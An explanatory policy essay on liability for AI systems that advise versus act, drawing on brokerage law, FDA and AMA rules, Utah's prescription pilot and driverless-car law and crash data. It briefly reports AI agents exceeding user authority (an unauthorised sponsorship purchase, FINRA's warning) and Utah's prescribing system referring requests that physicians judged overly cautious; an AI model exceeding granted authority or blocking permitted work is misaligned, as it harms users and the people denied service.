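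The method behind the target is more useful to a clinic than the number, because it starts from the harm that people already accept and requires the new system to cause less. A clinic should not copy the number itself, which covers failures that can kill hundreds of people at once. If it waited for one error in a billion, it would never automate anything, and its patients would continue to receive the wrong renewals that its doctors miss.

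### Why these methods fit general-purpose AI poorly

To measure reliability, engineers need to define a failure, count how often people use the system and keep the system the same after testing it. Pan and colleagues explain that AI systems often fall short on all three. Developers have no agreed definition of a failure. Reports of incidents seldom state how many tasks the system performed, so no one can calculate a failure rate from them. Evidence of reliability also goes out of date when a developer changes the model, its instructions or the tools it can use.

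The clinic can meet these conditions fairly well. It knows what a wrong renewal is, it can count renewals, and it can require new tests before each update. The company that sold Alice her booking assistant will find them harder to meet, since her next request may be unlike anything it tested.

Both the military and the automotive schemes also begin with a list of hazards. A company assessing a booking assistant would probably list wrong dates and double payments, but not a break-in at a cloud service. The Department of Defense requires code analysis for the most critical software, but this reveals little about a neural network, whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set in training. A separate NDIA presentation in 2023 noted that the military standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning and was being revised. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and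 colleagues, 2026) concludes that engineers still have no settled way to assure the safety of autonomous systems, and that much current practice copies methods for conventional ones.

Grading by control is still useful because the grade applies to a function rather than the whole model. A firm can list what a general-purpose agent's permissions allow, even though it can't list everything the agent might try. If the agent can search for sponsorships but can't agree to one, its mistakes about sponsorships are only bad advice. If it can spend up to 500 francs without asking, an unauthorised purchase in Davos costs its user at most 500 francs instead of 24,000, even if nobody knows how often the agent makes mistakes.

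## Investment and medicine: separate rules for recommending and deciding

A spending cap limits what an agent can buy without asking. Investors have long set similar limits on their brokers. American law also gives a broker who recommends trades different duties from a manager who chooses them. Regulators and doctors are working out a similar division for medical software.

### When the client approves each trade

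In a nondiscretionary account, a broker may suggest trades but makes only those the client approves. In a discretionary account, the client lets a broker or manager trade without asking each time. Software in the broker's place would be an advising system in a nondiscretionary account and an acting system in a discretionary one.

The Second Circuit's *De Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns & Co* (2002) shows how little a broker owes a client who makes his own decisions. Henryk de Kwiatkowski, who leased and sold aircraft, used currency futures to bet that the dollar would rise. His positions at Bear Stearns reached a face value of $6.5 billion. In December 1994 he was $228 million ahead, but by the following March he had lost $215 million overall.

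Bear's staff had talked to de Kwiatkowski throughout, and its chief economist had told him the dollar was undervalued. Two of its futures salesmen became pessimistic in February, but de Kwiatkowski testified that he never received their report. On Friday 3 March he considered closing his remaining positions. Bear's staff advised him to wait because fewer people trade on a Friday afternoon. The dollar fell when overseas markets opened on Sunday. His expert witness estimated that selling on Friday would have saved $53 million. A jury found Bear negligent and awarded him $111.5 million.

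The appeal court reversed the verdict. In a nondiscretionary account, a broker must carry out orders competently and give honest and complete information when recommending a trade. These duties normally end with each trade, so Bear had no duty to watch the account or volunteer warnings between trades, however often it had advised the client before. It could have been liable for advice that was unsound when given, but the judges found too little evidence of negligence.

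Earlier courts had given two reasons for this rule. A broker could not physically tell every customer every fact that might affect an investment. And a client who lost money could always find some fact the broker had not mentioned, then testify with hindsight that it would have changed his mind. The first reason is much weaker for software, which can easily monitor thousands of accounts, but the second applies equally.

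Under an exception to this rule, a broker can owe wider duties to a client who has impaired faculties, or who knows so little about investing that the broker effectively controls the account. De Kwiatkowski was rich, experienced and fond of risk, so he did not qualify. An inexperienced investor who approves every trade an app suggests might have a better argument for the exception, particularly if she can prove this from the app's records.

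### When the manager decides

FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, requires a client to give written authority to a "stated individual" before that broker can decide what to trade in the client's account. The broker's firm must also accept the account in writing, approve each discretionary order promptly, and check the account often for excessive trading. A broker without this authority who has been told what to buy may still choose the time and price that day.

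In *Leib v Merrill Lynch* (1978), a federal court in Michigan described the duties of a broker who manages a client's account. He must manage it to suit the client's needs and objectives, follow and respond to market changes, report each completed trade, and explain the risks of what he is doing. De Kwiatkowski would have had a much stronger claim under these duties, although a manager who takes reasonable care is not liable merely because an investment loses money.

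By contrast, a broker without discretion who buys shares the client never ordered is generally liable for the loss, even if the shares looked like a sensible purchase. If the client doesn't object quickly, a court may treat the silence as approval. The account agreement can also authorise a trade in advance. Bear relied on such a term when it could not reach de Kwiatkowski on the morning of 3 March and sold 18,000 of his contracts to meet a demand for more collateral. In *Conway v Icahn* (1994), however, a broker was liable for selling a client's investments without permission after the client had received no notice that the collateral requirement had changed.

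This rule would suit some disputes over AI agents better than negligence does. If the firm that supplied Sebastian Heyneman's agent had promised that it would commit money only with his approval, he would need to prove only the promise and the unauthorised sponsorship, not what a better spending cap would have cost. Without such a promise, he would have to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care.

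The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, set out their duties in a 2019 interpretation. An adviser must act in the client's best interest, whether recommending trades or making them, and cannot contract out of that duty entirely. How closely the adviser must monitor the account depends on whether the adviser can trade without the client's approval and on what the client is paying for. An adviser paid once for a financial plan is unlikely to have to monitor it afterwards, while one who charges a continuing fee to manage a portfolio must monitor it fairly extensively.

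On the same day, the SEC drew a sharper line for brokers, who can usually give incidental advice without becoming subject to the law on investment advisers. It said that a broker with unlimited discretion over an account has gone beyond incidental advice, although temporary discretion, such as while a client is on holiday, may be acceptable.

Automated managers already work under these rules. Wealthfront, whose software manages clients' portfolios, told clients who used its tax-saving service that it would monitor their accounts for wash sales. These are repurchases made so soon after a sale that the investor can't use the loss to reduce tax. The SEC found in 2018 that Wealthfront had not done so, and that wash sales had occurred in at least 31% of those accounts. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Because Wealthfront had broken a specific promise,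 the SEC did not have to decide how reliable trading software should be.

### Two kinds of pension fiduciary

ERISA, the law on American workplace pensions, separates advice from decisions even more clearly. A company's pension committee can hire an adviser under section 3(21) to recommend funds and then make the choice itself, or it can appoint an investment manager under section 3(38) to choose them.

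A retirement plan's paid adviser and its investment manager can both be fiduciaries, who must act with the care, skill and diligence of a prudent person familiar with such matters. They differ in how they acquire that duty and who answers for a bad choice. Under a 1975 regulation, a paid adviser becomes a fiduciary only if the advice meets several conditions, including that it is regular, tailored to the plan and a primary basis for the plan's decisions. A manager is a fiduciary because they control the plan's assets. To qualify as an "investment manager" under section 3(38) of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, the manager must also be a bank, an insurer or a registered investment adviser, and must accept fiduciary status in writing.

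If the committee only took advice, it remains responsible for the funds it chose. If it appointed a manager, it is generally not liable for the manager's individual choices, though it must still select the manager carefully and monitor their work. The clinic could adopt the same arrangement. The developer would accept written responsibility for each prescription renewal its software sends, and the clinic would be responsible for choosing the software and noticing when it performed badly. The patient with arthritis would then have an obvious firm to sue, provided the contract also gave patients a right to claim.

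In its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority a user intended to give them, or work through so many steps that nobody could trace a decision afterwards. It suggested that firms decide where a person must be involved, restrict what agents can do and keep track of their actions. The report created no new duties, because FINRA applies its existing rules whatever technology a firm uses. It is unclear how those rules apply when an AI agent manages a discretionary account, since the agent is not obviously a "stated individual".

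### Software whose basis a doctor can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, not patients, and must not analyse medical images. It must also let the professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it.

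The clinic's advising system might qualify for the exemption if it showed the doctor the patient's other drugs, the records it had used and the guideline it had followed. The FDA's guidance also recommends telling the professional about missing or unexpected data, which here would include a hospital letter the software could not read. The acting version would not qualify, because no professional reviews anything before the renewal goes out. That would not automatically make it a device, but the developer would need another argument for avoiding FDA review.

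The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally didn't qualify for the exemption from device requirements, partly because of automation bias. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce those requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption. It remains stricter about urgent decisions, where a doctor may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

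Like the learned intermediary doctrine, the exemption relies on a professional's judgement. But a developer can qualify by making it possible for doctors to review the software's recommendations, even if they rarely do. A doctor who has four seconds for each renewal sees the same screen as one who has four minutes. The FDA could address this by asking developers for evidence of how often doctors catch the software's mistakes, at least when those mistakes can kill.

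### What jurors think of a doctor who disagrees

A doctor's freedom to reject advice also depends on the legal risk of doing so. Malpractice law generally protects doctors who follow accepted practice, even if an AI system recommended something else, but jurors may judge these cases somewhat differently.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each, an AI system recommended standard or unusual treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. When the system had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, rejecting it in favour of standard treatment did not similarly improve their judgement of the physician.

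Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50.0% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

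The participants read short stories online, without expert witnesses, a judge's instructions or other jurors to argue with. Still, a doctor who expected real jurors to react this way would have a reason to follow the software when unsure. That would lower his catch rate, especially in difficult cases, where a second opinion is worth having. Telling jurors the system's error rates could help, since an alarm that is usually false is weaker evidence that the doctor was careless.

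### Who should answer for an autonomous diagnosis

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, divides medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous systems. It published the classes as part of its system of billing codes, and it divides the autonomous class into three levels:

| AMA class | What the software does | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
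| Assistive | Detects relevant data | Interprets the data |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data | Interprets the results |
| Autonomous, level I | Reaches a conclusion and offers options | Must act to carry one out |
| Autonomous, level II | Starts diagnosis or treatment, with an alert | Has an opportunity to override it |
| Autonomous, level III | Starts diagnosis or treatment | Must take the initiative to contest it |

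"Autonomous" here means the software reaches its own conclusion, so a level I system can still be an advising system. A level II system works like the renewal that goes out at six o'clock unless the doctor stops it. At level III, the doctor has to notice a problem without being prompted.

In a 2019 policy, the American Medical Association (AMA) argued that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and should carry suitable insurance. The policy would also make anyone who requires doctors to use an AI system liable if that requirement prevents the doctors from reducing the risk. The AMA's position is unsurprising, since it represents doctors, who would otherwise have to pay. But the argument that developers know more about their systems' weaknesses is sound, and it is stronger when no doctor has examined the same evidence.

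IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, had already accepted this kind of responsibility. Its software tests people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the retina, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. In 2018 the FDA authorised the software, IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), as the first autonomous diagnostic AI system. The company carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the software's diagnosis when a clinic uses it as directed.

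Before the main trial, the company and the FDA settled on thresholds of 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the test detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites and could fully analyse the results of 819. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the other 621. After adjusting for how they recruited participants, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

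Both results beat the thresholds, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not establish at that confidence level that true sensitivity was above 85%. A clinic that required such proof would have needed a larger trial or a better result.

The test's two kinds of mistake also have different effects. If it refers a healthy person, they see a specialist unnecessarily, and the specialist can correct the mistake. If it clears someone with the disease, they may not be examined again for a year, which could have happened to 25 people in the trial. A positive result is advice, because someone has to arrange an appointment, but a negative result is in practice closer to an act, because it takes effect when everyone does nothing. Whether 25 missed cases are acceptable depends on the alternative, and many people with diabetes don't get the yearly eye examination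 that doctors recommend.

### Utah's prescription pilot

The Utah pilot is moving more gradually from advice to action, and the people who set it up have been less clear about who will pay. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same article, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello explains that courts have not worked out liability for such systems, mostly because nobody has brought them a case. Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to collect damages, but the patient must first show that Doctronic is liable.

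The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. The state also promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being named as the prescriber on a renewal the AI authorised, as long as the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. From the second phase, a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who has not yet looked at it. This arrangement is reasonable for the doctor, who did not make the decision, but a patient who sees the name may assume the doctor did.

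On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that the service was already operating safely at the standard of care. This answered the immediate concern but defended only the advising phase. The board was mainly worried about what would happen once physicians no longer reviewed each renewal beforehand.

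After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its system and physicians had disagreed. Outside testers found weaknesses that a deliberate misuser might exploit, but the state judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

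The system has mostly erred on the side of caution. Fierce Healthcare reports that it declined to approve 28% of requests in the first five months and passed them to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals (nearly nine in every 100 requests) overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would spare some patients a delay, but the first-phase results would no longer describe the system in use. Physicians should review the newly approved kinds of case before the system handles them alone.

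*Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck from the State of Utah, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a fairer comparison than perfect agreement, since doctors disagree among themselves. The state has also begun an independent evaluation, removed one drug from the list and had the terms and conditions changed to clarify liability.

It is unclear how many renewals physicians will check in the second phase. The agreement requires them to check every one, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10%. Checking 10% would leave about nine in ten wrong renewals undiscovered unless a patient or pharmacist noticed them. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months. The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, so under the agreement it needed an extension to continue beyond that October.

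Utah has allowed other companies to go further. Legion Health has permission to renew some psychiatric drugs, but its system must refer patients to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health's system can issue first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians will approve the system's prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, they will review prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them. After that, they will check a sample each week.

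Even after 100 correct prescriptions in a row, the system's true error rate could still be nearly 3%. That may be acceptable for a cream, especially since the system can choose only from treatments the company has approved in advance, but it would be much less acceptable for a blood thinner. Mello warns that permission for one limited use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use, and the state has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

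Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also asks whether federal rules apply to Nolla, and whether only a licensed human may prescribe the creams. Because Nolla's system relies on facial images, it would have trouble qualifying for the decision-support exemption, even while a physician approves every prescription.

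### Where AI agents differ

In both fields, whoever takes over a decision usually takes on wider duties, though the basic standard is still that of a prudent manager or a competent doctor. A fund manager has to keep monitoring the portfolio, and the maker of the eye test had to prove its accuracy before anyone could rely on it without a specialist. In both fields, the label given to a role or product does not settle which duties apply. A broker who effectively controls an account can owe the client more than the contract provides, and software does not qualify as decision support merely because a doctor is nearby.

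These rules transfer best to agents that do one job. A general-purpose agent might move someone's savings and also reorder their medicine, so the developer would need to know which profession's rules applied to each step. Senator Warner's proposed duty of loyalty would address part of this problem, but it would not specify how accurate the agent had to be at either task.

Giving discretion to an agent is also much easier than giving it to a fund manager. An investor signs a document that names the person she trusts, and a firm has to accept the account. An agent's user may simply change a setting, perhaps because she is tired of approving requests. She may be thinking only of her current task and not of what else the setting will allow later. A closer equivalent to a discretionary account would require separate permission for payments, prescriptions and other actions with serious consequences.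 Each permission would have limits and would expire unless she renewed it.

An agent also cannot take responsibility for its decisions as a manager can, so a company has to accept that responsibility in writing. A company that sells an eye test knows roughly how many patients the test will misdiagnose and can buy insurance accordingly. The supplier of a general-purpose agent would have to accept responsibility for tasks that its users have not thought of yet. It could instead accept responsibility only for specified tasks, such as payments up to a fixed amount, and require the user's approval for everything else.

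## Driving: a legal threshold for handing over control

When Britain's new scheme takes effect, people will be allowed to stop watching the road only in a car for which a named company has accepted responsibility. Driving also provides the best evidence on how AI systems that act compare with people, because driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles in cities where the police also record human drivers' crashes.

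### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, a standards body, grades automated driving from Level 0 to Level 5. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, describes the upper levels in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 3, the person can look away in specified conditions but must respond when the car requests it. A Level 4 car needs no supervision under certain conditions, such as within one city. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere, do not exist.

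Responsibility for watching the road therefore passes from the driver to the system between Levels 2 and 3. But a Level 2 car is already an acting system by the test applied to the clinic's software, because it keeps going if the driver does nothing. The driver can override the car, just as the doctor can stop renewals before six o'clock. The doctor has hours to do this, while a driver at 62 mph travels about 28 metres every second. IIHS adds that the monotony of supervising a car wears down people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

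### A driver who looked for his phone

In *Benavides v Tesla*, the jury divided the fault for a crash involving a Level 2 car between the carmaker and the driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot switched on, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

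McGee accepted that he was at fault and had settled with the claimants before the trial. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. He testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury valued the claimants' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury believed Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. Tesla argued that it should not be held responsible for a distracted driver. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

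Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief objecting that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million.

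The verdict fits the rule that a defendant who should have guarded against another person's later carelessness is not excused by it. When a system leaves a driver nothing to do except pay attention, the obvious danger is that he will stop. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere. General Motors had already sold a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Still, this is one jury's decision, and Tesla had won two trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. The driver also had his foot on the accelerator, which makes the case a weak example of someone misled into doing nothing.

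### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* avoids some of this difficulty because it does not count a supervised car as self-driving. Under the Act, a car travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This excludes Level 2 systems, however well they drive, because a driver must supervise them.

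The transport secretary may authorise a car that can travel autonomously, safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. The secretary must judge safety against a published statement of principles. Under the Act, those principles must aim to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with the cars than without them.

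The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human drivers too. In the negligence case *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held even a learner to the standard of a competent, experienced driver. The Act therefore holds a system that acts to the standard people already had to meet, but changes when someone checks that the standard is met. After an accident, a court usually considers a few seconds of one person's driving, but before a model carries anyone, the transport secretary has to assess everything it might do.

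Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard. The company must be reputable, competent and financially sound. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits a traffic infraction, meaning something that would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge if a person were in control. Officials must assume that they can prove nothing about that hypothetical driver's state of mind, so they do not have to decide what the car intended. Ayres and Balkin recommended objective tests of this kind for AI in general.

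The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. McGee could have looked for his phone in such a car without driving carelessly. He would lose this immunity if he had deliberately tampered with the equipment to use the system where it was not authorised. He could still be prosecuted for leaving the car parked illegally or failing to pay a toll.

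If the car needs the person in the driver's seat to take over, it must give a warning they can perceive and enough time to respond. Their immunity generally ends when that time runs out, but the car must also deal safely with a person who never responds. If the car fails to do so and an offence results, they keep their immunity. The company designing the car therefore cannot assume that the person will always respond.

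The immunity covers only criminal law. Compensation is covered by the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires the insurer to pay if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. An injured pedestrian would not have to prove that anyone was careless, though she would if a person had been driving. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills explains that the insurer can then claim against anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer, and that a victim's own carelessness can reduce her damages. If the car is uninsured, the owner pays.

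Nobody can use these rules yet. Most of the 2024 Act is not in force, and the transport secretary cannot authorise any car until the safety principles take effect. The government published a draft of the principles on 17 June 2026. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation ran until 9 September, and the final version is due before Parliament in 2027. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the government has not listed any vehicle under the 2018 Act either.

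### Germany and California

Since 2017, Germany has allowed drivers to look away from the road if they stay ready to take over. They must take control when the car requests it or when it should be obvious that the system can no longer operate as intended. This leaves them more exposed to liability than a British user-in-charge, who can generally wait for the car's request.

A 2021 German law allows driverless cars in approved areas. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre remotely, but need not watch it continuously. Germany had less to change about compensation, because a car's keeper was already strictly liable for accidents whoever was driving. Victims can therefore claim from the same person whether a human or a machine made the mistake. Germany did double the maximum a keeper owes for deaths and injuries in one accident, to €10 million,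 when an automated system was driving.

California requires companies that operate driverless cars to have a permit and $5 million of insurance or equivalent security. A company must satisfy the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its cars are safe to operate on public roads, but the statute does not use a human driver as the standard for comparison. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

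The state's power to withdraw permission has mattered more than its power to grant it. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it concluded that the company had withheld information about the crash. A careful human driver might also have hit her, but would probably have checked where she was before moving again.

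### What 271 million driverless miles show

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12 and a half years. Showing that they were modestly safer would take billions of miles, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving alone.

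Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now almost covered that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area. This does not settle the question about deaths, because RAND's figure assumes no deaths occur. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The company says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

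Injury crashes are common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. As its benchmark, Waymo uses the crash rate of all human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, adjusted for where its taxis drive and for injury crashes that people never report. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove, while Waymo's cars had about 183. Human drivers would have had 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, and Waymo's cars had 3.

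*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, also matched the hour and day when comparing Waymo's first 127 million miles with human driving, because human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the average and Waymo does much of its driving at night. In its own assessment, IIHS counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

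| Study | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Reduction in crashes (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | All local drivers, matched for place | Any injury: 82% (79% to 85%); serious injury or death: 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Scanlon and colleagues, to September 2025 | 127 million | All local drivers, matched for place and time | Any injury: 82% (77% to 88%); serious injury or death: 90% (78% to 100%) |
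| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | All local drivers | Police-reportable: 68% (59% to 75%) |

The intervals for Waymo and IIHS are approximations based on the number of driverless crashes, and they leave out uncertainty about the human rate. IIHS's result is based on only 64 crashes and varies between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. IIHS gives a rate only for Waymo because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

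### The dispute over the baseline

How a driverless car compares with human drivers can depend heavily on location. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). A driverless car that matched the national average would therefore improve safety in Memphis but reduce it in Boston.

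Some of the difference in injuries also comes from driverless cars being empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from every driverless operator and found that the car was empty in about half of driverless crashes. Among crashes of comparable severity, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure was 44% when the car had people in it, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Those avoided injuries are a real benefit for public safety, but they are not evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that its cars also have 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag inflates, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

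Jang found better evidence of skill in rear-end crashes. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. Driverless cars could be hit more often because they brake abruptly, which would explain part of this difference, but Jang saw no sign of that in the data.

A crash rate also leaves out other harm. Streetsblog NYC (2026), a transport news site, objects that Waymo's cars have parked in bike lanes, passed school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. It adds that they spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's cars, which adds traffic. Extra miles alone are unlikely to cancel the reduction in injuries, because at 18% of the human injury-crash rate, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced. But if a passenger would otherwise have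 taken the bus, the Waymo trip adds a car journey instead of replacing one.

The largest disagreement is over whether to include drunk, tired and distracted drivers in the baseline. Waymo defends including them because it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If careful drivers have half as many crashes as drivers in general, then measured against them, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 64%, but IIHS's 35% reduction in San Francisco would become a 30% increase. The choice of baseline therefore matters most when a system is only slightly better than average.

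### The average driver, the careful driver and the best machine

A car that is slightly safer than the average driver would reduce injuries if it replaced drivers at random. But a careful driver who switched to it could be at greater risk, as could the cyclists she would have avoided. Licensing a machine that drives like a mixture of sober and drunk people would also be odd when the law forbids people to drive drunk. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that respondents to an earlier Law Commission consultation all agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

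The careful driver is a better threshold but harder to measure. The draft British principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, rather than a crash rate. The Department for Transport rejected a numerical target because British trials are too small to test one and crash statistics become available only after a car is on the road. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete threshold, the skill of a driver good enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

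Waymo instead simulates a careful driver. Its model, ReD, estimates when an attentive person would notice a danger and whether they would brake, swerve or do both (Waymo, 2026). The company can then test whether its software would avoid the same crash. Simulation can cover thousands of dangerous situations without endangering anyone. However, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026), the research behind the model, has seven authors, four of whom work for Waymo. A regulator should choose the situations and check the simulated driver's reactions against those of real people, because a model that reacts too slowly would make the standard too easy to meet.

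The strictest option would be to compare each new system with the best one available. If Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a rival with 20% fewer would look unsafe by comparison. But Waymo may not operate in the rival's city, and a rule that only the leader can meet would protect the leader from competition. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that introducing slightly safer cars early could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

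Cars driven by humans keep improving too. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features.

The careful driver makes the most sense as the standard for entering the market. The average crash rate can then show whether the roads have become safer. In lawsuits over defective design, the best available system should be used as evidence that a reasonable alternative existed. The argument over non-standard features in Tesla's appeal is partly about how far a jury may go in comparing a product with the best available system.

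### Tasks with no licence or accident record

The clinic could adopt the same threshold and require its software to be no worse than a careful doctor. Doctors have licences and usually insurance, but nobody keeps a shared record of how many prescription renewals they get wrong, so the clinic would have to create one. It could take 2,000 old requests, have specialists work out the right answers from the full records, and give doctors enough time to read and answer the same requests. If the doctors got 12 wrong, the clinic would have an error rate of 0.6% to compare with the software's.

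A general booking agent is harder to compare with a person. No examiner has written down what a competent human assistant must do, and the agent's tasks have no common unit like the mile. Reserving a table and agreeing to a sponsorship each count as one task. Even for cars, a rate can mislead if the incidents and miles come from mismatched records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but warns that the incidents come from several places and include near misses, while the miles come only from California.

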